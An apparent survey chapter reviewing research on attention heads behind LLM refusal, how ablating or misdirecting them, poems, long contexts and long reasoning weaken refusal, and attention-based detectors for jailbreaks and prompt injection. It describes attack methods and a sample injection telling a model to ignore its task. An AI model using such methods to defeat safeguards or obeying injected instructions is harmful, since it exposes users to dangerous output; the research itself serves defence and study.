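The team also looked for heads that matter across a whole dataset. They measured how much ablating heads changes the main patterns in the final layer's vectors, and built up groups by adding one head at a time. The table gives the resulting change in attack success on Llama-2-7b-chat, in percentage points.

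| Ablation | Test set | One head | Three heads | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | MaliciousInstruct | +63 | +72 | +66 |
| Equal attention | JailbreakBench | +58 | +68 | +63 |
| Near-zero output | MaliciousInstruct | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Near-zero output | JailbreakBench | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Both methods remove the information that a head normally selects. If losing that information were enough to break refusal, both should have broken it. Only the first makes the head produce an unusual output, an average of everything before it, so the damage may come from this output rather than from the loss of the normal one. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that redundancy in the network hides the effect of shrinking a head's output.

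The two methods' ten highest-scoring heads hardly overlapped in Llama-2, so the rows may differ in which heads the team ablated as well as how. The gap between the methods was also much smaller in Vicuna, where ablating one head raised attack success on JailbreakBench by 24 points with equal attention and by 16 with near-zero output. Removing a head's output can also matter in Llama-2, where near-zero output raised attack success by 41 points on the same test set when the team chose three heads separately for each query.

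An answer counted as a successful attack if it contained none of a long list of refusal phrases. The team also excluded very short and repetitive answers, which removed some nonsense, but fluent replies that were harmless or off-topic could still count as successes.

Another of their experiments suggests that most of what these heads do comes from pre-training, not alignment training. They replaced all the attention parameters of an aligned model with those of its base model, which had no safety training, and the aligned model remained almost as safe. The heads may already detect relevant features after pre-training, and alignment training may mainly change how the rest of the network uses their output.

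### Fifty heads, and training that spreads the work

Huang and colleagues select heads by their contribution to the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, they take a head's output o at the last token and compute

s = |o · r| / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. They then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero and have Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise harmful content, judge the answers.

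They tested this on 50 AdvBench prompts in four models. Harmful answers became much more common as they ablated more heads. For example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to poison someone's food but wrote a detailed answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads ablated. The main experiments don't include a comparison with ablating random heads.

The score ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so a head that pushes against refusal can rank as high as one that supports it. Such heads seem to exist, since *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models suppress refusal. Ablating them should make a model refuse more, so fewer than 50 heads might be enough if the ranking kept the sign.

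Ablating too many heads causes other problems. Qwen-7B-Chat apologised for not understanding the question in 46% of its answers to harmful prompts with 200 heads ablated, and in none with 50 ablated. A keyword test would count these apologies as refusals, although they more likely show that the ablation damaged the model.

If refusal depends on a small share of the heads, making more heads contribute to it might protect a model. Huang and colleagues tried this with attention head-level dropout (AHD). They fine-tuned models on their own responses to 256 harmful instructions while switching off each head with a probability of 50%, so the models had to learn to refuse with whichever heads remained. They also trained the models on harmless instructions with all heads active, to preserve their other abilities.

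After AHD, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the team ablated heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks far better. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers under four attacks, before and after AHD.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38 → 0.7 | 71 → 0 | 80 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
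| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2 | 81 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21 | 75 → 8 | 100 → 4 |

Most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than two points. Refusal rates on harmless questions that sound suspicious changed by between −2.4 and +2.0 points, so the models didn't become much more cautious.

These are large improvements, but AHD both makes more heads contribute to refusal and gives the model extra training on how to respond to harmful instructions. The table compares each trained model only with the original, so the extra training may account for part of the gain. Comparing AHD with fine-tuning on the same examples without dropout would separate the two effects.

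### Heads that attend to the system prompt

Srivastava and Panda look at where a head's attention goes. Their Safety Attention Score, or SAS, is the average share of attention that the answer's tokens give to the system prompt:

SAS = (1/|O|) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j, i runs over the |O| tokens of the answer, and j runs over the tokens of the system prompt. A score of 0.7 means 70% of the head's attention goes to the system prompt while the model generates the answer.

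This criterion has two weak points. The score doesn't account for value vectors, so a head with a high score may add very little to the residual stream. A model can also refuse without a system prompt. Llama-2-7b-chat complied with only about 4% of harmful queries when Zhou and colleagues tested it without one.

The system prompt's effect on refusal depends on the model. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B so that it could no longer represent the refusal direction. Attacks then succeeded on 79.9% of requests without a system prompt and 22.6% with one. For Qwen 7B with the same edit, the rates were 74.8% and 79.2%.

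Srivastava and Panda's ablations show that the models could refuse without their 20 highest-scoring heads. They don't show that refusal is spread over the whole network, because the heads that matter may attend to the harmful request instead.

Attention patterns can help identify heads involved in refusal if they are measured on the right tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) selected heads whose attention to the harmful request fell as a model's written reasoning grew longer. Ablating six of them weakened the refusal signal more than ablating six random heads. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied models that can leave their reasoning section empty and selected heads that attended strongly to the empty section. Removing these heads also reduced refusal more than removing random ones.

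### Does misdirection do more harm than removal?

Srivastava and Panda's Attention Redistribution Attack places a few tokens before the user's request to draw attention away from the system prompt. The attack minimises SAS in a model's three most safety-heavy layers and doesn't directly optimise for compliance.

The attack succeeded against Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 on 36% of 200 prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The success rate was 30% against LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and 1% against Gemma-2-9B-it. The researchers see the contrast with their ablation results as evidence that misdirecting a head does more harm than removing it.

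The Llama-2 results support this idea, because equal attention broke refusal where near-zero output mostly did not. But the attack and the ablation also differ in which heads they affect. Mistral's 20 highest-scoring heads are spread over 12 layers, and no three layers contain more than eight of them. An attack on three layers targets 96 heads, at least 88 of which were not ablated, and the attack tokens can also affect heads in other layers.

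A preliminary test on ten prompts compared objectives for the attack. On Mistral-7B, the version that targeted three layers reduced SAS by 82.5% and succeeded on four prompts. Another version, which ignored attention and was optimised only to make compliance more likely, reduced SAS by 42.3% and also succeeded on four. This result contradicts the paper's claim that optimising the output alone did worse than the attention-based attacks on every model. On LLaMA-3-8B, the three-layer version succeeded on three prompts and the output-only version on none, which fits the claim better. Ten prompts are too few to settle the matter.

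The success rates are uncertain because the researchers used refusal keywords to judge the answers. This method can inflate the attack's success rate, although they argue that it cannot. If the added tokens cause the model to ramble or misunderstand the request, its answer counts as compliance as long as it contains no refusal phrase. The researchers describe keyword matching as HarmBench's default, whereas Arditi and colleagues used a classifier that HarmBench supplies for judging answers. Running that classifier on the same answers would show how many were harmful.

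Srivastava and Panda also suggest that Gemma resisted because its safety heads are more dispersed. In LLaMA-3-8B, layer 0 accounts for 52% of the total SAS of the top 20 heads, while no layer in Gemma-2-9B accounts for more than 18%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar contrast with a different measure. The heads that contributed most to a shared refusal direction were concentrated in late layers in its Llama and Qwen models but more spread out in its Gemma model.

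Still, three models are too few to establish that dispersion protects against the attack. They also differ in their training data, tokenisers and alignment methods, as the researchers acknowledge. Mistral's top heads occupy 12 layers and LLaMA-3's only seven, yet the attack worked slightly better on Mistral. A version of the attack that used more tokens and targeted every head did succeed against Gemma on two of the ten preliminary prompts. The AHD experiment is better evidence that dispersion protects because it compares the same model before and after training, though the extra training on harmful instructions leaves some doubt.

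### Heads that detect harm and heads that promote refusal

The three ways of selecting heads measure different things.

| Study | A head scores high if | Intervention | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | disabling it changes the next token's probabilities or the final layer's vectors | equal attention or near-zero output | refusal phrases |
| Huang and colleagues | its output has a large component along the refusal direction | zero output | Llama Guard 3 |
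| Srivastava and Panda | it attends strongly to the system prompt | zero output, or added tokens that draw attention away | refusal phrases |

Which heads appear most important in Llama-2-7B-Chat depends heavily on the criterion used. Zhou and colleagues found the most important safety head in layer 2, while Huang and colleagues ranked two heads in layer 12 and two in layer 16 among the top 50 for every prompt they tested. Both results could be right, since a head in layer 2 might detect signs of harm that heads in later layers use to promote refusal. Projecting the layer 2 head's output onto the refusal direction would then miss most of its influence, because the projection measures only a head's direct contribution.

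Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied how Qwen3-8B responds to harmful requests and to topics subject to political censorship in China. A head in layer 17 attended to the sensitive word in a prompt, and later heads strengthened the signal to refuse. The layer-17 head ranked 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads for direct effect on refusal, but ablating it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested. The effects were small, and replacing the head's activations with those from a harmless prompt closed only about 1% of the gap Frank measured between sensitive and harmless prompts.

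*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a similar chain, in which detection heads and certain feed-forward neurons supply information to later refusal heads. Ablating the neurons weakened the refusal heads more than ablating the detection heads did, so a list of attention heads alone leaves out part of the mechanism.

Weakening the internal refusal signal doesn't always change the model's answer. When Frank ablated the head that seemed to start refusal in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused all 30 requests. It refused 18 of 30 after an intervention on 26 heads across several layers. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found no single component or direction that controlled refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, though SmolLM2-1.7B did have such a direction.

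Refusal therefore probably depends on more than a few heads, to different degrees. Some heads matter much more than randomly chosen ones, but models can often compensate when one of them stops contributing. The clearest exception is the result for a single head in Llama-2, which relies on an intervention that leaves the head active but makes its attention abnormal.

### An experiment that could decide

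A direct comparison would apply all three criteria to the same model. Llama-2-7B-Chat is a good candidate because two of the teams have already studied it. Researchers could take the same number of heads from each ranking, plus random heads from the same layers, and test each group under zero output and under equal attention, with and without the system prompt. The test would use requests that played no part in choosing the heads, and a single classifier would judge all the answers. If the groups differ under the same intervention, the selection criteria explain at least part of the conflict. If the same heads matter under equal attention but not under zero output, the type of intervention also explains part of it.

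Testing the claim about misdirection also requires an attack that works on this model. The researchers would keep the attacked prompt unchanged and first use attention knockout to stop only the selected heads from attending to the attack tokens. If the model refuses again, the attack depends on those heads. Next they would block attention to those tokens in all the other heads instead. If the model still complies, misdirecting the selected heads is enough for the attack to work.

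If Srivastava and Panda's explanation is right, the model should comply in this second test but still refuse when the same heads' output is set to zero in the original prompt. Measuring the component along the refusal direction at the last template token would help explain the outcome. If misdirection works by weakening the usual refusal signal, this component should drop sharply in the second test but stay high when the heads' output is zero. If it stays high in both cases and the model complies only in the second test, the attack must act on something other than this direction.

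## Wording and length that draw attention away from a request

Optimised suffixes usually look like gibberish, but many jailbreaks are ordinary readable text. An attacker without access to a model's weights can put a harmful request inside a story, a poem or a long harmless task. This may work because the model refuses when it attends to the harmful words, and the surrounding text draws its attention away from them. Another possible explanation is that the new wording doesn't resemble the requests the model learned to refuse, so it doesn't trigger a refusal, and any change in attention is a side effect. Successful jailbreaks would show less attention to the request under either explanation, so measuring attention can't settle which is right.

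### Attention to sensitive words

Pu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feint and Attack*, measured how much attention two Llama-2 models gave to the sensitive words in a prompt, for which they used verbs and nouns. Their measure is

A = (1/Z) Σ αₜₗₕᵢ

where αₜₗₕᵢ is the attention weight on sensitive word i at step t of the answer, in layer l and head h, and Z turns the sum into an average. They compared five attacks that rewrite harmful requests in readable language, with GPT-4o as the judge of success.

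| Attack | Llama-2-7B: A | Success | Llama-2-13B: A | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0096 | 12% | 0.0092 | 15% |
| TAP | 0.0089 | 23% | 0.0091 | 29% |
| DeepInception | 0.0087 | 28% | 0.0085 | 27% |
| ReNeLLM | 0.0070 | 43% | 0.0072 | 67% |
| BaitAttack | 0.0053 | 65% | 0.0048 | 86% |

Attacks with lower attention to sensitive words generally succeeded more often, but there were only five attacks, and they differed in much more than attention. Prompt length alone could produce the whole trend in A. If a model attended equally to every token, a weight of 0.0096 would correspond to a prompt of 104 tokens and a weight of 0.0053 to one of 189. An attack that adds text around the request will therefore lower A even if the text is not especially distracting.

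The success rates are also inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, ReNeLLM's rate on Llama-2-7B is 64.2% in one table and 84.2% in another. At 84.2%, ReNeLLM would beat BaitAttack despite leaving more attention on the sensitive words.

Pu and colleagues then built their own attack, which generates many rewrites of a request and keeps those with low A and widely spread attention. It succeeded on 97.5% of requests against Llama-2-7B. Success fell to zero when they removed the rewriting step, but this removed the whole disguise, not only the attention criterion. Choosing among the same rewrites at random would test whether the criterion helps.

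Their defence has a similar problem. It computes a risk score from how widely the prompt spreads the model's attention, and adds a safety warning to prompts that score above a threshold. On Llama-2-7B, it cut the average success rate of nine attacks from 44.6% to 1.7%. Self-Reminder, an earlier defence that reminds the model to behave responsibly and doesn't measure attention, cut it to 3.4%, so most of the reduction may come from the warning rather than the risk score.

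### Following attention during an attack

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, used a measure that compares each request with itself. They added up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request, with and without the attacker's surrounding text:

attention rate = attention to the request with the added text / attention without it

A rate of 0.3 means a head gives the request 30% of the attention it gave before. The team used 100 requests from AdvBench to calculate the rate for every head in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

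They started with GCG suffixes. In Gemma, the median rate was about 0.8 at the start of the search and 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so its length can explain the initial drop from 1 to 0.8 but not the later drop to 0.3.

Some attacks have no step-by-step search to follow. One is many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a series of compliant exchanges before the request. For these attacks, Hu and colleagues took finished prompts and replaced a random share of the text surrounding the request with a placeholder, varying the share from 100% down to zero. As more of the original text remained, attacks succeeded more often and the attention rate fell. The same happened with AutoDAN's readable prompts.

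This experiment changes the text rather than the attention itself. Replacing half of a story with placeholders also destroys much of its meaning, and that loss could restore both the refusal and the attention to the request. The evidence that attention causes the jailbreak is therefore still correlational, though better controlled than in *Feint and Attack*.

Hu and colleagues did change attention directly in their proposed defence, Attention Sharpening. It divides the attention logits of the prompt's tokens by a temperature T below 1, while keeping the prompt's total share of attention the same:

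new weight of token i = P × exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's logit, P is the prompt's original share of attention, and j runs over the prompt's tokens. They tested it on prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was necessarily 100%.

| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Answer quality, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 75% | 79.5 → 78.1 |
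| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53% | 79.1 → 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47% | 86.8 → 84.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 28% | 87.1 → 84.4 |
| Average | 51% | 83.2 → 80.7 |

Answer quality is the percentage of ordinary prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to an older reference model's. Token Highlighter, an existing defence that weakens suspicious tokens in the input, did about as well, with 48% attack success and 82.9% answer quality, but it needs more memory.

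Sharpening, like the rescaling used for long inputs, shifts attention toward whichever tokens already have the highest logits. These may be the attacker's tokens, so sharpening doesn't necessarily return attention to the request.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could work in two ways. The model may recognise the request and refuse because attention concentrates on it, or it may lose track of the request and fail to give a harmful answer because attention concentrates on the surrounding text. Only the first would support the claim that jailbreaks succeed by drawing attention away from the request. Counting how many failed attacks ended in a refusal and how many in an irrelevant answer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

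### Poems

Poems are a good test of the distraction account because they can keep a request's intent while changing nearly all of its style. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 1,197 harmful prose prompts and on poems that another model had made from them. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 10.4% of the prose prompts and 46.9% of the poems.

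The team measured the model's attention to six kinds of prompt token, including figurative language, harmful content and punctuation, over the first 50 tokens of the answer. They measured it separately for four groups of layers and three phases of the answer, which gave 72 numbers per prompt, and trained simple classifiers on these numbers.

| Task | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Tell poems from prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
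| Predict an unsafe answer to prose | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Predict an unsafe answer to a poem | 65.8% | 0.722 |

AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Predicting "safe" for every poem would be right 53% of the time. More complex classifiers did no better overall at predicting safety.

Attention only weakly predicted which poems succeeded, even though it was measured in the answer itself, when the model had often already begun to refuse or comply. If poems worked simply by drawing attention away from harmful content, attention should have predicted their success fairly well. The measurements that distinguished poems from prose were also largely different from those that predicted safety. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model detects poetic form, but mostly separately from how it detects harm.

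The result counts against a simple version of the distraction account, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention. For each token, the team kept only the highest weight from any of a layer's 40 heads, then averaged across layers 7 to 39. This could hide a change in a few refusal-related heads. The poems were also 3.3 times as long as the prose on average, which probably made the two formats easier to tell apart.

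A separate experiment tested which features make poems effective. The team removed poetic devices from poems that had worked and added them to prose that the model had refused, using 30 pairs of prompts for each test. A typical device changed the outcome in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme made seven of the 30 prose prompts succeed, but in all seven the rhyme had required replacing openly harmful words with synonyms. Putting the harmful terms back into the poems led to refusals, and taking them out of the prose led the model to comply. Replacing more neutral words had no such effect. At least for this model, these results favour the rival explanation that the poems work because they avoid the words that normally trigger refusal.

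### Long inputs

Adding enough harmless text dilutes attention to everything else, so the distraction account predicts that models will refuse less often in long contexts. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a benchmark in which models use simulated software tools to carry out harmful tasks. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task.

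Refusal rates did not change in a consistent direction. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first and then more often as the input approached its maximum length.

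A lower refusal rate didn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast also lost performance faster when the padding came after the task than when it came before. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that the model then has to attend across a large gap between the task and the point where it starts work, which would have been uncommon in training. This is plausible, but they did not measure attention. The experiment shows that length and position change behaviour, but not whether diluted attention is the reason.

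### Long reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text also competes for attention. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* tested s1-32B on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. The model complied with 27% when the researchers cut its reasoning short, 51% with its usual reasoning and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. An attack that had models work through a long harmless puzzle before the harmful request succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests against four commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

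The prompts in the s1-32B test differed in more than the length of the reasoning. In a more controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B, the researchers used the same puzzle each time and cut off the reasoning at six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. The component along the refusal direction in the later layers got weaker as the reasoning got longer for harmful requests, but hardly changed for harmless ones. Because the researchers set the length themselves, this is evidence that long harmless reasoning weakens the refusal signal.

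To test whether attention was responsible, they divided each head's attention to the harmful request by its attention to the puzzle in the prompt. If the reasoning only diluted attention, both amounts would fall in the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same. The study reports that attention shifted away from the harmful request as the reasoning grew longer, which suggests that dilution was not the only cause.

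The study ablated heads that showed this shift and established that they play a role in refusal, but not that their loss of attention caused the signal to fade during long reasoning. Restoring those heads' attention to the request, while leaving the reasoning in place, would test this directly. An intervention supports the claim that length has an effect, but the role of diluted attention is still partly an inference.

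The content of a model's reasoning may matter as much as its length. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open-weight reasoning models. Holding the reasoning text fixed made the final decision to refuse or comply much more predictable. In models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could completely determine the decision. A model that starts by working on a puzzle may therefore already be likely to comply before its attention has shifted far from the request.

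### Detecting jailbreaks from attention to the system prompt

A change in attention can help detect a jailbreak whether or not the change causes the jailbreak. In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) pass each user message through a small language model together with a system prompt that warns against jailbreaks. They record how much each head in the last layer attends to each token of the system prompt when the model produces its first output token. With a 20-token system prompt and 32 heads, this gives 640 numbers, which a separate classifier uses to label the message as a jailbreak or harmless.

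They trained the classifier on 1,400 jailbreaks and 4,500 synthetic harmless prompts. The test set contained 269 known jailbreaks, 577 new ones written by a system of language models, and 2,000 ordinary factual questions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of jailbreaks caught (recall). All results are for thresholds at which precision was above 99%.

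| Detector | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Classifier on OpenAI text embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Classifier on Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At this precision, an F1 score of 0.86 means the detector caught about 75% of the jailbreaks, and 0.62 means about 45%. Siska and Sankaran argue that attention generalises to new attacks better than embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector. The results for the OpenAI embeddings support this, but the Sentence Transformer classifier hardly got worse on new jailbreaks.

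The high precision depends on how common jailbreaks were in the test. With the 577 new jailbreaks, that precision is consistent with up to four false alarms in 2,000 harmless questions. If only one message in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same error rates would produce up to about 2,000 false alarms and about 750 correct ones per million messages. Real users also send long documents, code and fiction, which resemble jailbreaks more than short factual questions do. The best system prompt appears to have been chosen by its score on the new jailbreaks, which would inflate the results.

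Siska and Sankaran acknowledge that a poorly designed system prompt gives no useful signal, and that any change to it requires regenerating the training data. The small model's short context window also limits how long a message it can check.

### Distraction or unfamiliar wording?

The detector worked best with Phi-2, which has no safety training and gave a refusal-like response to only 8% of the new jailbreaks. Phi-3.5-mini, which has safety training, responded that way to 41% of them but produced a weaker attention signal. Jailbreaks can therefore change attention even in a model with little refusal behaviour. At least part of the shift seems to be an ordinary response to unusual text, as the rival explanation predicts.

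*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also supports that explanation. The study split harmful requests into fragments that looked harmless on their own, spread them through long texts and ended with a neutral question. The 15 models tested generally refused the requests when they were stated openly, but refused less often when they had to be inferred. Tests with harmless material showed that the models could often find and combine such fragments. Inattention to the relevant text is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, since the models could retrieve the information without recognising the result as something to refuse. More reasoning improved refusal somewhat, apparently because the models recognised the harmful intent more often. This need not contradict *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, where the extra reasoning was about an unrelated puzzle.

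The rival explanation works best for attacks that reword the request, such as by turning it into a poem or scattering it in fragments. It is less convincing when the request stays in plain language and only the surrounding text changes, as with GCG suffixes or Qwen3-14B's long reasoning. The model would normally refuse those exact words, so something in the added text must interfere, and a loss of attention to the request is a plausible cause.

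The two explanations also predict different results if researchers increase attention to the request without changing the prompt. If distraction is the problem, the model should refuse again, whether the request is plain or metaphorical. If unfamiliar wording is the problem, the model should still comply with the metaphorical version. Li, Jiang and Wei come close to this test in *DeTAM*, with a defence that identifies attention heads sensitive to jailbreaks and redirects attention towards the user's core intention. They report better resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that attention has some causal role. Comparing the defence's effect on reworded and plainly worded requests would show how far that role extends.

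## Injected instructions and the detectors that watch attention

In a prompt injection, an instruction in outside data competes with the user's. The developer usually knows which tokens hold the user's instruction and which hold the data, so a detector can measure how much attention each part gets, much as AttentionDefense does with a fixed system prompt. The best-known detector of this kind does very well on short texts but much worse on software agents, and it is better at finding injections that succeed than those that fail.

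### A summary with a rival instruction

Suppose a user asks a model for a one-sentence summary of a notice that the town library will open on Sundays. In a second version of the notice, somebody has added a sentence telling the model to write a limerick about cats instead. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last token of the prompt, so what that token attends to can affect the answer. The table gives invented attention weights from that token for one head.

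| The last token attends to | Original notice | With the rival instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a summary | 60% | 18% |
| Text about the library | 10% | 3% |
| Rival instruction | – | 70% |
| System prompt and template | 30% | 9% |

With the old logits unchanged, every old weight shrinks to 30% of its former value. This head's output now comes mostly from the rival instruction. The model may still write the summary, since other heads may attend to the request and later layers may not use what this head adds.

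Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2025, found this pattern in real models and named it the distraction effect. Under a prompt injection, certain heads shift their attention from the original instruction to the injected one. The team examined Llama3-8B on Open-Prompt-Injection, a benchmark that hides one text task inside the data for another. In one example, the model has to correct the grammar of a passage that also asks it to classify a message as spam. For each head, they added up the attention weights from the last token of the prompt to the tokens of the original instruction:

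A(I) = Σᵢ αᵢ

Here αᵢ is the weight on token i, and i runs over the tokens in the instruction I. The total was clearly lower for attacked prompts in some heads but not in others. In the models the team examined, the heads with the strongest effect were mostly in the first few layers or the middle layers.

Hung and colleagues also compared several ways of presenting the injected instruction. The simplest adds it to the data. Others tell the model to ignore its task or falsely claim that the task is already complete, and the strongest combines these methods. The more often a type of attack succeeded, the less attention the original instruction received across all heads. The team attributes the attacks' success to this loss of attention, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of attack types. The combined attack also adds more text than the simple one, and extra text draws attention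 away from the original instruction whether or not the attack succeeds.

### How Attention Tracker works

Hung and colleagues turned the distraction effect into a detector called Attention Tracker. It first selects a few heads, which needs doing only once per model:

1. GPT-4 writes 30 random sentences. Each becomes the data in a prompt whose instruction is to say a certain word.
2. The researchers make an attacked copy of each prompt by adding a basic injection, which tells the model to ignore the instruction and say another word.
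3. They run the model on all 60 prompts and record A(I) for every head.
4. They keep a head if its attention to the instruction is clearly higher without the injection.

The rule in the last step is

μ_normal − 4σ_normal > μ_attack + 4σ_attack

where μ is a head's average A(I) over one set of 30 prompts and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on normal prompts and 20% on attacked ones. With a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in both sets, the left side is 44% and the right side 36%, so the head qualifies. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the figures are 36% and 44%, and it does not.

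To check a new prompt, the detector averages A(I) over the selected heads to get the focus score, and rejects the prompt if the score falls below a threshold. The public code uses a slightly different score, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026) point out in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*. The code divides the attention on the instruction by the total attention on the instruction and data, which leaves out the system prompt and template. In the library example, the attention on the instruction falls from 60% to 18%, and the ratio falls from 86% to 20%.

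The four-standard-deviation margin keeps very few heads, only three of 1,024 (about 0.3%) in Llama3-8B. The next table shows how the margin affected detection on deepset, a collection of short prompts with and without injections. The measure is again AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Margin in standard deviations | Share of heads kept | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 100% | 0.821 |
| 0 | 83.5% | 0.824 |
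| 2 | 10.4% | 0.906 |
| 3 | 2.1% | 0.985 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.986 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.869 |

With a margin of zero, a head qualifies if its average attention to the instruction falls at all, and more than four fifths of the heads qualified. Part of that fall is probably dilution, because the attacked prompts are one sentence longer. Adding a harmless sentence of the same length to the normal prompts would have removed the difference in length. The strict margin reduces the problem, since one extra sentence would rarely cause such a large change in heads that respond only to length.

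Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Attention Tracker's AUROC was 0.99 to 1.00 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.97 to 0.99 on deepset. Prompt-Guard, a classifier that Meta trained on many known attacks, scored 0.97 and 0.75 respectively. Hung and colleagues call their method training-free because it needs no existing collection of attacks, but it does learn from labelled examples, using the 60 prompts to select which attention heads to track.

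One of their side experiments raises doubts about what the focus score measures. The deepset prompts come without a user instruction, so the team supplied one. They tried 14 texts on a small Qwen 2 model, and the AUROC stayed between 0.893 and 0.979. A meaningless string of letters gave 0.967, and a statement about a news channel gave 0.972. Neither text asks for anything, so an injection could not have distracted the model from a task. The detector apparently responds to how strongly the data attracts attention, with the text in the instruction's place serving mainly as a baseline.

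### What happens with long documents

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a working detector also needs a threshold for flagging them. Hung and colleagues averaged their AUROC over different pairs of tasks, so the best threshold may have differed from pair to pair.

In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Attention Tracker with their own detector on four datasets of short texts and two of long ones. The table shows how often Attention Tracker flagged clean data and how often it missed an injection.

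| Dataset | Clean data flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 0% | 53% |
| Dolly | 0% | 76% |
| MMLU | 0% | 59% |
| BoolQ | 0% | 100% |
| Musique (long) | 99% | 0% |
| NarrativeQA (long) | 98% | 0% |

On these datasets, the detector in effect separated long texts from short ones. It caught every injection in the long documents because it flagged nearly all of those documents, whether or not they contained an injection. The comparison comes from a team with a rival method, and a different threshold would have given different error rates. But when Zou and colleagues varied the threshold on the four short datasets, no value kept both false alarms and missed injections low on all four.

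The softmax arithmetic predicts this kind of trouble. Suppose a head gives each of 20 instruction tokens a logit of 4 and each ordinary data token a logit of 0. An injection then adds ten tokens, each with a logit of 5. The table gives the focus score as the public code computes it.

| Length of the data | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 96% | 42% |
| 5,000 tokens | 18% | 14% |

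A threshold of 60% makes no errors on the short text but rejects every long one. Lowering it to 16% would separate the two long cases but miss the injection in the short text. The difference the detector relies on also shrinks from 54 percentage points on the short text to less than 4 on the long ones, so small variations between documents could hide it.

Hung and colleagues gave Llama3 the same instruction with data of different lengths and concluded that length has little effect, because the focus score fell far more slowly than the length grew. This is the wrong comparison for a detector, since even a slow fall causes false alarms if it brings the score of clean data down to the level of attacked data.

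### Agents that read tool results

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching a mailbox or making a bank transfer. The model reads the text that each tool returns, and an attacker may have written some of it. This text is often long and full of structured records, unlike the single sentences that Attention Tracker uses to select its attention heads.

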